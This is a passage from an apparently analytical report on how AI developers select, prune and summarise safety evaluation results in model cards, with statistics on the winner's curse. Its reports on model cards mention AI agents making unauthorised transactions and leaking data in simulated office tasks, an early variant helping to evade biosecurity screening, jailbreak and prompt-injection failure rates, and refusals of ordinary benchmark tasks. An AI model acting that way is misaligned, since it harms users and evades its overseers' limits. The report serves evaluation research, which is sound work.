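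People who compare models across many benchmarks also have to choose which ones to include. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use *multiplicity* to mean one part of this problem, which is that a skill gains influence over an average when several similar benchmarks measure it. The word usually refers to the extra false positives that come from running many tests. Nobody in their experiments chose benchmarks because of the results they gave, so the work measures how much the choice could matter, not how much bias it has caused.

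Lin and Lin collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They then added four copies of one benchmark, with identical scores, and did this separately for eight benchmarks. The copies contain no new information, so they should not change a good ranking. When every benchmark had equal weight, models moved by 1.95 places on average. Giving less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions closely resembled those of many others reduced this to 0.63 places.

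Moving two places among 354 is a small change, and a change in rank can't be converted into a failure rate. But a developer could improve a pooled safety score in the same way, by adding more tests of a type the model passes easily.

Lin and Lin also found that dropping benchmarks loses a little information, even when nobody drops them to flatter a model. Using the same models, they compared how well a curated list of ten benchmarks and the full collection predicted the order of the models on held-out benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.804 with the short list and 0.839 with the full collection.

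Their collection of 5,371 published scores fills only 10.3% of the table of models and benchmarks. Some cells are empty because the benchmark did not exist when the developer released the model, or because it was irrelevant or expensive to run. Some developers may also have run a benchmark and withheld a poor score. The table cannot show how common this is, because a cell is empty whether nobody ran the benchmark or nobody published the result.

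### When the inflated score belongs to the baseline

Selection can also make a claim harder to prove. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who tests several versions of a model on a set of questions, keeps the best one (the *parent*), and trains it further to produce a new version (the *child*). The developer then wants to know whether the child is better than the parent. If the developer reuses the parent's old results, the child has to beat a score inflated by luck.

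They measured this in 64 experiments on producing the correct forms of words. In each, they chose the best of three parents on 256 questions, trained a child from it, and tested both on a separate sample. On average, the parent's score on the original questions was 2.17 points too high. The child's was only 0.52 points too high, because it had inherited only part of the parent's luck. Training raised accuracy by an average of 2.59 points on the separate sample, but the gain appeared to be only 0.94 points on the original questions. Across all their studies of this kind, the average overstatement of the parent's score ranged from 1.30 to 3.27 points.

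An average bias in the safe direction does not by itself limit how often a bad update passes, so Chen and Li use a formal test. The test uses only the questions on which parent and child differ. A question is a *repair* if the child is right and the parent wrong, and a *regression* if the reverse is true. When the child is no better than the parent, each difference has at most a 50% chance of being a repair. The developer accepts the update only if a fair coin, flipped once for each difference, would produce at least as many heads as there are repairs no more than 5% of the time.

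Chen and Li prove that choosing the parent for its high score can only make a false upgrade less likely. If a repair were changed into a regression, the parent would have one more correct answer and would have been more likely to be selected. Its selection is therefore evidence for regressions and against repairs. For a child that is no better than its parent, the chance of passing stays at or below 5%, whichever parent was selected.

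The proof needs several assumptions:

- The questions are independent draws from one population, and any new questions come from the same population.
- Every answer is simply right or wrong, by the same rule in both tests.
- The developer keeps the parent with the highest score and has a fixed rule for ties.
- The developer settles how each parent would be updated before anyone sees the results on these questions.

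The parents can resemble each other in any way, which matters because versions of one model often fail on the same questions. The last assumption is the easiest to break. If a developer trains several children and keeps the one that scores best on the reused questions, luck inflates the child's score instead of the parents', and Chen and Li give an example in which the guarantee then fails. The guarantee also covers only one update, so errors can accumulate over several.

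Reusing old results saves money because the developer runs only the child. A budget of 256 answers then allows 256 comparisons instead of 128. In 48 experiments on sorting bank customers' messages, this method accepted 22 of 24 updates designed to help and none of 24 designed to do harm. A test with fresh questions on the same budget accepted 21 of the helpful updates and none of the harmful ones. In the word-form experiments, the fresh test accepted slightly more of the helpful updates, 28 of 32 compared with 26. The two methods were about equally accurate because the extra comparisons roughly made up for the harder baseline.

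The inflated baseline did not give enough protection without the formal test. A simpler rule accepted any update that looked even slightly better. In the word-form experiments, it let through four of the 32 updates designed to do harm, and three of those lowered accuracy on the separate sample.

This argument supports the safety claim that a new model fails less often than the old one, if the old one was chosen for its good results and the new one was not. It does not support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, because that claim involves no comparison with a baseline whose good results were partly luck. A developer who drops the languages with the most failures is also selecting on the new model's own results.

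### The missing measurement for contexts

These figures don't transfer directly to a safety report that covers selected contexts. A leaderboard picks one winner, whereas pruning can keep many contexts. The standard errors also differ. A score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the estimated overstatement on SWE-bench Verified is half of that. A failure rate of 1% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.44 points. An error half that size is only about 0.2 points, but it would make a true rate of 1% look like 0.8%, which matters if the tolerance is 1%.

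Researchers could measure the effect with existing data, such as the 60,112 responses in Gringras's study of scaffolds or the results of the ten-language exercise. They would randomly split each context's prompts in half, drop contexts based on their results on the first half, and compare the remaining contexts' pooled failure rates on the two halves. Xu and colleagues made the same check with models instead of contexts. It would show how much pruning understates the failure rate on real safety tests, where some contexts are truly worse than others and the calculations for identical contexts don't apply.

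It would not show how often developers prune. Measuring that would require the full list of contexts that a developer tested, including those missing from the published report.

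## What do model cards disclose about the contexts that were tested?

Outsiders see a developer's model card, but rarely everything the developer tested. The current cards from OpenAI and Anthropic are long, cover many contexts and include some poor results, but they are much less informative about missing contexts. The developer may never have tested a missing context, may have found the test unreliable, or may have dropped it because of its result. A reader usually can't tell which, so a gap in a card is not evidence of pruning.

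### What OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the basic measure is the *safe completion rate*, the share of test conversations in which the model's answers and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. Other tests use *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get around a model's training to refuse, and *indirect prompt injections*, malicious instructions hidden in material such as a web page that the model reads. OpenAI summarises the results in several ways:

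| Test | Contexts | Summary of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Users under 18 | Sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | A score for each area |
| Static jailbreaks (a fixed set of prompts) | Biology, violence, cybersecurity | Refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Attackers that adapt to the model's replies | The model succeeds only if it resists every attempt |
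| Indirect prompt injection | Attacks in third-party content | An average over queries |

These summaries support different claims. In the multi-turn test, if an attacker has ten attempts, the model fails if it gives even one unsafe answer. The prompt injection figure is an average failure rate, which fell impressively from 3.77% for the previous model to 0.21%. But if there were ten equally common kinds of attack, one of them could still have a failure rate as high as 2.1%.

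OpenAI compares these results with those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, not with a tolerance. It says it tests the model without the production safeguards to make sure the underlying behaviour meets its "safety bar", but it doesn't define that bar as a failure rate there.

The comparison probably favours the new model, Astra. OpenAI built its main set of harmful prompts around cases where its existing models were not yet responding ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If prompts are chosen because earlier models failed on them, those models score badly partly through bad luck. A new model that was no safer would fail on somewhat different prompts and so look better on this set. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models are expected to do worse on the static jailbreaks, because it instructed attacking models to write prompts that would defeat those earlier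 models. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. These prompts test whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attackers, but they don't remove its advantage over earlier models. Chen and Li studied a bias in the opposite direction, which favoured the old model.

On requests that combine text and images, Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for hateful content fell. OpenAI reports the fall and says it is not statistically significant. That does not show that the two models are equally safe, because, as Altman and Bland warned, a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance.

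OpenAI describes how it built these sets of prompts but not when it settled the list of categories. A reader can sometimes work this out from the previous model card. If the categories are the same, the developer chose them before it had any results for the new model, so those results cannot have influenced the list.

### Poor results in Anthropic's summary

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards. Its chapter on harmful requests has separate headings for single messages, longer conversations, child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and election integrity. The results on prompt injection have separate headings for coding, computer use and web browsing.

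Anthropic reports some unfavourable results in the executive summary. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Including these results makes it less likely that Anthropic simply removes poor ones, but it cannot show that the card is complete.

The summary also shows that safety instructions in the *system prompt* (text that the operator gives the model before the user's first message) improved the handling of harmful requests on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. Anthropic reported a similar improvement for another model, Claude Opus 5, over its use through the programming interface without a system prompt. A company that builds its own product on the model should therefore look at the results without those instructions.

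Sometimes a developer has a good reason to extend a result to a version it did not test separately. When Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported an alignment assessment of Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5 to be similar because both use the same underlying model. That reason does not depend on the test results, and readers can judge how well it applies given that the two versions have different safeguards.

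It is harder to tell from the card's headings whether harmful requests were tested in different languages. Anthropic warns that output quality varies by language. The card has a heading for multilingual performance among the capability tests, but its headings for harmful requests are organised by policy area and conversation length. A good capability score in a language does not show that the model refuses harmful requests in that language.

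Disclosure also varies between developers. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) compares how several slightly older reports deal with social bias. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 mentions a test on BBQ, while Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro concentrates on safety and review processes. The paper found little or no explicit discussion of bias in the report on DeepSeek 3. Together, the reports give readers very little basis for comparing the three models on bias.

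### Tests that appear and disappear

OpenAI published two related documents in the weeks after the Astra card. They are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Their contents lists differ:

| Separate heading for | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 7 October | GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October |
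|---|---|---|---|
| Users under 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe completions by agents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Static jailbreaks | Yes | No | No |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | No |
| MentalHealthBench | No | Yes | Yes |

This table supports only limited conclusions. The documents cover different models, and a result can appear without its own heading, as may have happened under "Jailbreaks" in the Terra addendum. The tests of agents were missing for Sol and Luna but returned less than three weeks later, so OpenAI had not abandoned them. It had also added an appendix on Sol and Luna to the Astra card in September, and may have seen no need to repeat everything in an update. But the contents lists would look the same if the two models had done badly as agents and OpenAI had left out the results.

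OpenAI does explain some changes. In the Astra card, it retired two older prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had *saturated* them: scores were too close to perfect to be used to distinguish between models. It had introduced its present set of harmful prompts for much the same reason. Dropping contexts because of good results tends to lower an overall score, so it does not make the model look safer. But if a later model does worse on the retired tests, readers of its card won't know.

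One test that Anthropic kept measures how well a model can run an influence campaign on its own. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated people as targets. That may be right, but it is also a convenient reason to discount a bad result. Anthropic reports both the result and its reason for discounting it, so readers can judge that reason for themselves.

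OpenAI also added the tests for users under 18 in an August update on GPT-5.6, as part of its work on safety for teenagers. It explained that it ran all safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users because that setting covers the vast majority of use. This reason for leaving out higher settings has nothing to do with their results, but it doesn't help someone who uses one of them.

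By November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's September contents list has "Coding Deception" in the corresponding chapter, and readers cannot tell from the titles whether OpenAI renamed the test or replaced it. OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests in September, reran Astra on the new versions and added the results to Astra's card, so readers can still compare old and new models. OpenAI records such revisions in a change log, where it also notes that it removed a plot comparing models on one measure "to reduce confusion".

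Anthropic's chapters have changed less. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog review of Anthropic's November card, gives section numbers for harmful requests, influence campaigns and prompt injection that match those in the September card. But matching headings don't rule out changes to the categories under them.

### Restricting a use and leaving out a result

Suppose the developer in the ten-language example blocks the chat model from answering in the four languages where it complied with harmful requests. A claim about the other six then covers all permitted use. If the developer only leaves the four languages out of the summary, people can still use the model in all ten. The model card could report no failures in 300 prompts across six languages in both cases.

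Readers can tell the difference only if the developer publishes the poor results, states the restriction and explains how it is enforced. Even then, the developer has chosen the six remaining languages for their good results, so the claim about them needs the same statistical care as before.

Anthropic states its main restrictions openly. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial projects in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. These are examples of visible restrictions, although they respond to what the model could help people do rather than to a low score in some context.

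*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that OpenAI responded by restricting some uses, changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes model cards, approved of OpenAI's plain reporting but noted that the change had only partly solved the problem.

A developer can also respond to a poor result by changing the model and repeating the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case in detail. SecureBio, an outside tester given early access on 26 October, asked the model for help in evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every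 request. The model was released publicly on 17 November.

If readers had seen only the second result, a perfect score, they would not have known about the earlier failure. The score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI knew about the problem when it updated the model. If the update targeted requests of this kind, the model may still respond badly to others. However, users were in less danger than the first result suggests, because every variant with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout.

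Restrictions are harder to enforce on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 106 came with an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models but does not mention it in the models' cards or licences. More than 60% of the 500 had permissive open-source licences, which leave little legal room to restrict use. Developers also often have no practical way to monitor how people use a downloaded model. If a developer declares a language out of scope for an open-weight model, people can still use the model in that language almost as easily as before.

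### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Chae and colleagues also found that 498 of the 500 models had a card, but only 376 had fields specific to safety. Cards often contained general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without details of what the developer had tested or how the model failed. The amount disclosed depended on the developer's habits and had almost no relation to the model's popularity. Part of this analysis counted safety-related keywords, which shows that a card mentions a subject but not that anyone tested it.

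One proposal for open-weight models is a standard safety card that lists which other models influenced the training and describes how the model behaves under realistic attempts at misuse. The card, the use policy and the licence would all have to agree, which is meant to make it harder for developers to disclose selectively. This seems unlikely to expose a missing test result, since policies and licences don't normally contain test results. The card also makes numerical safety benchmarks optional. The proposal's suggestion of outside audits is more promising, because an auditor could ask for the results that the developer left out.

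In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) want readers to be able to trace every combined score to its parts. They identify each result by five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, the *split* (a subset such as one subject or language) and the scoring rule. In their example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500. A reader who saw only "0.994 on MATH" might think the score applied to the whole family of mathematics tests.

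Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. These figures cover AI evaluation in general, not just safety, but they suggest a reader can rarely check a developer's summary against someone else's.

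The system makes some omissions visible. If a public benchmark has ten known splits and a developer reports six, readers can see that four are missing. They can't see what is missing from a private set of tests, because there is no public list to compare with. Reuel and colleagues also leave promises made before a test to *preregistration*, in which testers record their plans in advance. They limited the system to information likely to be in published documents already, because people have tended not to adopt reporting tools that require them to fill in new forms.

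The choice of prompts can change a verdict as much as the choice of languages. Vladimirova and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on descriptions of Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They used four types of prompt, varied the wording and the model's settings, and counted stereotyped keywords. The keyword rate was above 5% for all four groups when prompts asked the model to continue a story, and below 5% for all four when they asked for a personnel memo. An evaluator who used only one of these two types could honestly report that the model failed for every group or for none, depending on which they chose.

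Vladimirova and colleagues therefore propose a *Fairness Card*, in which evaluators state the types of prompt, the groups and combinations of groups, the number of samples for each prompt and the uncertainty. Evaluators would also have to explain how they handled refusals. Many audits drop refusals as missing data, which can hide that a model refuses some groups more often than others. The card protects well against an undisclosed choice of prompts, but an evaluator could still try several types of prompt and fill in the card only for the one with the best results.

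### A floor for every dimension

The proposal that deals most directly with averages comes from *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), which studied a system that helps defence lawyers in California argue that a sentence reflects racial disparity. Ordinary software computes the statistics, and a language model writes a report explaining them. Another model and three human experts then score each report on nine dimensions, from 0 to 1.

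Under their framework, a team may release a system only if the average score passes a threshold *and* each dimension passes its own *floor*. The team has to choose these numbers before the scores arrive, so that it can't fit them to the results. For a single dimension *d*, with average score *Q*, the two conditions are

average of all *Q_d* ≥ overall threshold, and *Q_d* ≥ floor_*d* for every *d*.

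The framework applies both conditions to the AI judge's scores, and also to the experts' scores if the experts agree well enough. If the dimensions were contexts, the first condition would correspond to a pooled claim and the second to an every-context claim.

Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge that they did not set any floors in advance themselves. In a trial with 30 reports, the AI judge's scores averaged 0.92. With a floor of 0.80 for each dimension, the system would have failed on comparing different statistical methods (0.74) and explaining the limitations of the data (0.75). They decided to improve the system instead of releasing it.

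The same scores for the 30 reports give different averages depending on which dimensions are included and how they are weighted. Without the two weak dimensions, the average would be 0.97. When Komarla and Szymanski were choosing a language model, they gave the comparison of methods five times the weight of the other dimensions because it had been the weakest in an earlier round. With those weights, the average would be 0.86.

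The example illustrates the rule well but doesn't test it, because Komarla and Szymanski chose the floor of 0.80 after seeing the scores. With a floor of 0.70, the system would have passed on every dimension. The scores are also uncertain. The AI judge gave the explanation of limitations 0.75 and the human experts gave it 0.96, but the experts agreed with each other so little that Komarla and Szymanski did not treat the experts' scores as reliable. The framework compares average scores with the floors, but for a safety claim the developer would have to compare a confidence bound with the floor, as in the earlier examples.

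Two other parts of the framework would help readers detect pruning. A team has to record which dimensions it added, removed or redefined since the previous round, and issue a card for every round, including those that do not lead to a release. If a safety team did the same for the languages it tested, a reader could see that ten had become six and look up the results for the missing four. This would work only if the records were public and somebody checked that they were complete.

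### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. According to Chae and colleagues, developers must give documentation to companies that build a model into their own products, and they can meet this duty by following the EU's code of practice. The code's standard form covers the training data, the model's capabilities and limitations, copyright, and intended uses and restrictions. Models under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

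None of these items lists every context the developer tested or records when the developer chose them. A known weakness in one language could well count as a limitation that the developer has to document. But this documentation is for companies that use the model in their products, and ordinary readers may never see it. The Act has also led to public documents, such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes the model's training data and not the tests.

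California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose safety risks. According to Chae and colleagues, it applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anthropic's single compliance framework for the California and EU laws describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Disclosure thresholds based on computing power target the models most likely to cause a catastrophe, but they are a poor guide to where selective reporting matters, because a model below both thresholds could have millions of users in dozens of languages.

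## How far does the basket-trial penalty carry over to model cards?

To calculate α*, a statistician has to know how many contexts the developer started with, the rule for dropping them, and what would have happened if none had survived. Model cards rarely give all three. The reason for the penalty applies to them anyway, because a developer who keeps the contexts with the best results keeps some of them through luck. Other differences between drugs and AI models change how likely a false assurance is, mostly for the worse:

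| Condition | Basket trial | Model card | False assurance, compared with a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing on noisy results | Yes | Yes, if the developer prunes | Same mechanism |
| Data used both to choose and to test | Part of the final data | All of it, unless the developer runs fresh prompts | More likely |
| Number of contexts examined | Listed in the protocol | Often unknown to readers | More likely |
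| Rule for dropping a context | Written in advance | Usually unpublished | More likely |
| If every context looks bad | The trial stops | The developer can revise and try again | More likely |
| Use of what was dropped | No approval for that disease | Often continues | No more frequent, but more harmful |
| Tolerance and test | Stated | Often missing | Undefined |
| Noise beside real differences | Often large, because patients are scarce | Can be small, because prompts are cheap | Less likely |
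| Errors shared between contexts | Few | Many, from shared prompts and graders | More likely |
| Match between test and use | Imperfect | Sometimes poor | Could go either way, and α* does not correct it |

### Luck in other fields

The calculation isn't specific to medicine. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders had to estimate the value of what they were buying, and the highest bid tended to come from someone who had overestimated it. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

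Groups of three or four bidders made part of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost money. Similarly, a developer with more contexts has more lucky results to choose from.

### An unknown list and an unwritten rule

Two model cards could both report, in the same words, a pooled result for five languages that is significant at the 5% level, but differ in their chance of a false assurance. If the developer fixed those five languages in advance, the chance was at most 5%. If the developer started with ten, all exactly at the tolerance, and kept the ones that looked better, the chance was 55%, as calculated earlier.

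Even a developer who hides nothing can leave the number of contexts unclear. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and combined the results into one overall rate. That could count as seven contexts (one per language), 16 (one per policy area) or 112 (one per combination). Anthropic also ran the test both with and without the system prompt used on claude.ai, which doubles any of these counts. A developer could prune at any of these levels.

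A clinical study shows how much readers gain from knowing every group that was tested. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, looked for groups of intensive-care patients for whom two models differed in how well they predicted death. The study specified 158 groups in advance and corrected for testing that many, allowing for patients who belonged to several groups. Nine groups had a difference distinguishable from a preset minimum. The group with the highest vulnerability score, cardiac patients aged 80 or over, was too small to support a conclusion. Only the broader group of cardiac patients had both a distinguishable difference and enough data. If the study had reported only its top-ranked group, readers could easily have mistaken a chance result for a real difference.

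In medicine, outsiders may also question the list of diseases before there are any results. *The use of complex clinical trials*, a regulatory review, describes a planned trial of three rare diseases with different genetic causes but similar biology and symptoms. Regulators accepted the plan to put them in one protocol, mainly for logistical reasons, but asked the company to justify its choice of diseases. The AI laws described earlier don't require developers to justify their list of contexts in this way.

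The rule for leaving results out can be just as unclear. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how outside evaluators scored Claude Fable 5, which refused many benchmark tasks or switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in the score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, the model refused about 35% of tasks, and one of the comparisons covered only "untouched" tasks. These tests measured ability, not safety, and each approach is defensible. But an evaluator who saw all the scores before choosing an approach would have several chances at a good score.

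Choosing pools without a rule does not always add much error by itself. In the earlier example of two languages at the tolerance, pruning led to a false assurance 9.75% of the time. If the developer instead tries all three possible pools (either language alone, or both) and reports any that passes, the rate rises only to 11%. But a developer can also choose among prompts, graders and settings, and nobody can calculate the error rate of a choice without knowing the alternatives.

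### Starting again instead of stopping

In the basket trial with five indications and an interim threshold of 0.05, the overall error rate stays at 2.5% partly because 77% of trials of a useless drug have to stop at the interim analysis.

Suppose an AI developer uses the same design but responds to a complete failure by writing new tests and starting again, until at least one context survives. Every attempt then eventually reaches the pooled test, and the chance of a false assurance rises to 2.5% divided by 23%, or about 11%. If the developer also starts again whenever the pooled test fails, that chance approaches 100% as the rounds continue. It is 22% after ten rounds, even if each complete failure counts as a round.

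These figures assume that only the tests change. A developer can also change the model, often quickly, whereas a drug company can't alter its drug halfway through a trial. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, and added instructions to claude.ai's system prompt before launch. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% with the full one. It would make no sense to forbid such repairs just to keep the error rate simple. But if a developer uses the same conversations to find a fault and then to test the repair, a good result partly reflects how well the repair fits those particular conversations.

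Developers also revise tests in ways that make false assurance less likely. OpenAI repeatedly revised one test to provoke unwanted communication between AI agents. Anthropic replaced its set of conversations about influence operations with one that counts partial help as a failure. It also revised a test in which an automated attacker tries to get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It removed two tasks because they no longer worked, not because of any model's results, then added seven tasks and reran four models on the new set.

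OpenAI's "blocking" alignment evaluations, introduced as a condition for using Astra models inside the company, are the closest thing to a binding stop in these cards. OpenAI can presumably train a failing model further and test it again, so the evaluations are a useful barrier but not a futility stop.

### Contexts that people go on using

When investigators prune a disease from a basket trial, the trial cannot lead to approval for that disease. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for it *off-label*, outside its approved uses. Beckman and Chen list data from such prescriptions as a possible basis for pruning. But doctors who prescribe a drug off-label know that the regulator has not approved that use.

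General AI models aren't approved separately for each language or task. Developers can restrict some uses, as Anthropic does in cybersecurity and biology, but people can still use a model in other contexts the developer left out of the summary. In the invented ten-language example, the model failed on seven of 200 prompts (3.5%) in the four missing languages. A carefully worded claim about the other six may still be true, but speakers of the missing four have no way of knowing that their languages were left out because of the results.

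OpenAI's results for Astra show how much leaving out bad results can change a summary. In simulated office work, without instructions on when to ask for the user's approval, the rates of harm were 6.8% for unauthorised transactions, 4.3% for data leaks and 1.7% for unauthorised messages. Four other kinds of harm did not occur. The simple average of the seven rates is 1.8%. Without the two highest, it would be 0.3%. OpenAI published all seven, so readers can see which harms were most frequent.

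### Claims without a tolerance

A type I error requires a null hypothesis, and many safety claims in model cards do not have one. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, without a system prompt, responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests, with a margin of error of 0.73 percentage points. It compares this with 96.34% for Opus 5 but gives no rate that the model has to reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its main claims about catastrophic risk in words, such as calling the expected harm from known misalignment "low". The judgement may be sound, but nobody can calculate how often the same reasoning would lead to a false assurance.

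Early basket trials had a related weakness. Most were exploratory and had no control group, and Beckman (2018) notes that a type I error rate is hard to interpret in such trials.

Readers can set their own tolerance for failures. If Anthropic's margin is a 95% confidence interval, the one-sided upper bound on Fable 5.1's failure rate is about 5.9%, so a company that could accept a 6% failure rate on these prompts would have evidence that the model meets its tolerance. But a company that chose 6% after reading the model card would be fitting its tolerance to the data.

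Without a tolerance, α* has no meaning. But selection still makes the reported average too good, and the bias is the same size whether or not anyone runs a test.

### How much luck remains when prompts are cheap

Suppose the contexts' true failure rates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Each observed rate is the true rate plus a sampling error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The developer keeps every context whose observed rate is below μ.

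The observed rates have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), because the variances of the true rates and the errors add up. Normal values that fall below the mean are on average 0.80 standard deviations below it. The contexts that the developer keeps therefore look better than average by

0.80 × √(σ² + τ²)

Some of this advantage is real and some is luck. On average, luck accounts for a share equal to its share of the variance, σ² / (σ² + τ²). Multiplying the two gives the amount by which the pooled figure understates the true failure rate of the kept contexts:

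bias = 0.80 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

The rest, 0.80 × τ² / √(σ² + τ²), is the real difference between the kept contexts and the average of all contexts. The table gives both parts in percentage points.

| Sampling error σ | True spread τ | Advantage due to luck (the bias) | Real advantage of the kept contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.27 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.003 | 2.39 |

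If the failure rate is about 5%, a sampling error of one percentage point requires roughly 475 independent prompts per context. Reducing the error to 0.1 points takes a hundred times as many, which is expensive but possible when a computer writes the prompts and marks the answers. This is AI testing's main advantage over basket trials, which cannot recruit a hundred times as many patients with a rare cancer.

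A quarter-point bias can still matter, because pooling also narrows the confidence interval. With σ at 1, τ at 3 and ten contexts kept, the usual 95% upper bound would be too low about 19% of the time instead of 5%. With σ at 0.1, that would fall to about 6%.

Anthropic's results give rough real-world values for σ and τ. For single requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's failure rate was 0.10% on child safety, 0.70% on suicide and self-harm, and 4.31% on disordered eating. The margins of error ranged from 0.15 to 0.96 points. If they are 95% margins, σ is about 0.3 and τ about 2.3, and the formula gives a bias of only 0.03 points. Three areas are too few to estimate τ well, and the full spread is probably wider, since all three have lower failure rates than the overall 5.33%.

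Some of the differences also recur. Anthropic traced most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances. Three weeks later, it named the same subject as the main reason another new model, Opus 5.5, scored slightly below Opus 5. The repeated result looks more like a real weakness than chance, although the two tests may have shared prompts.

Scores from long conversations are much noisier. Fable 5.1's 60% on suicide and self-harm has a margin of 14 points, about what 50 independent conversations would give, so the standard error σ is about 7 points. Even if the true rates in different areas had a standard deviation of 10 points, keeping only the areas that looked better than average would bias their average by about three points.

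### Errors that contexts share

The formula for α* assumes that luck in one indication is independent of luck in the others, which is reasonable when each indication has its own patients. In an AI test, all the contexts share a model, and often prompts and a grader too. If testers translate one set of prompts into ten languages and the set happens to be too easy, the model will look good in all ten.

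Errors shared by all the languages leave less room for cherry-picking, because they give no language an advantage over another, but pooling doesn't average them out. If a model is exactly at the tolerance in ten languages and the errors have a correlation of 0.1, a pooled test that treats the results as independent will give a false assurance 12% of the time, even without pruning. With perfect correlation, the rate would be 30%. An α* calculated for independent contexts would therefore be too lenient.

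A grader that is more lenient in some contexts than in others causes a different problem, because a developer who prunes will tend to keep the contexts where it is most lenient. *Decision System Engineering* makes the same point about any choice between estimates with different biases. A grader that underestimates every failure rate by the same amount makes all contexts look better but does not change their order. Anthropic uses a Claude model to grade political even-handedness, and in one hacking test the model under evaluation also judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. Uneven leniency is a real risk in multilingual tests, since the AI judge in the ten-language exercise disagreed with human annotators more often in some languages than in others.

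Let β be the standard deviation of the grader's bias between contexts. If this bias is independent of the sampling errors and the true rates, the formula becomes

bias = 0.80 × (σ² + β²) / √(σ² + β² + τ²)

More prompts reduce σ but not β. With σ at 0.1, τ at 3 and β at 1, the bias is 0.25 points, the same as with a perfect grader and a hundredth of the prompts, so the extra prompts give no advantage.

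Fresh prompts don't help either if the same grader marks them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that using separate data to choose and to evaluate prevents the winner's curse when the estimates are unbiased. It also shows that a biased estimate can be accurate and stable on the original data but badly wrong once a new policy changes the mix of cases.

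### Test prompts and real use

Even a correct α* accounts only for chance variation on prompts like those in the test. Levy and Perl cite research in which slightly rewording harmful requests, without changing their meaning, switched leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. That is far more than the chance variation in a large test.

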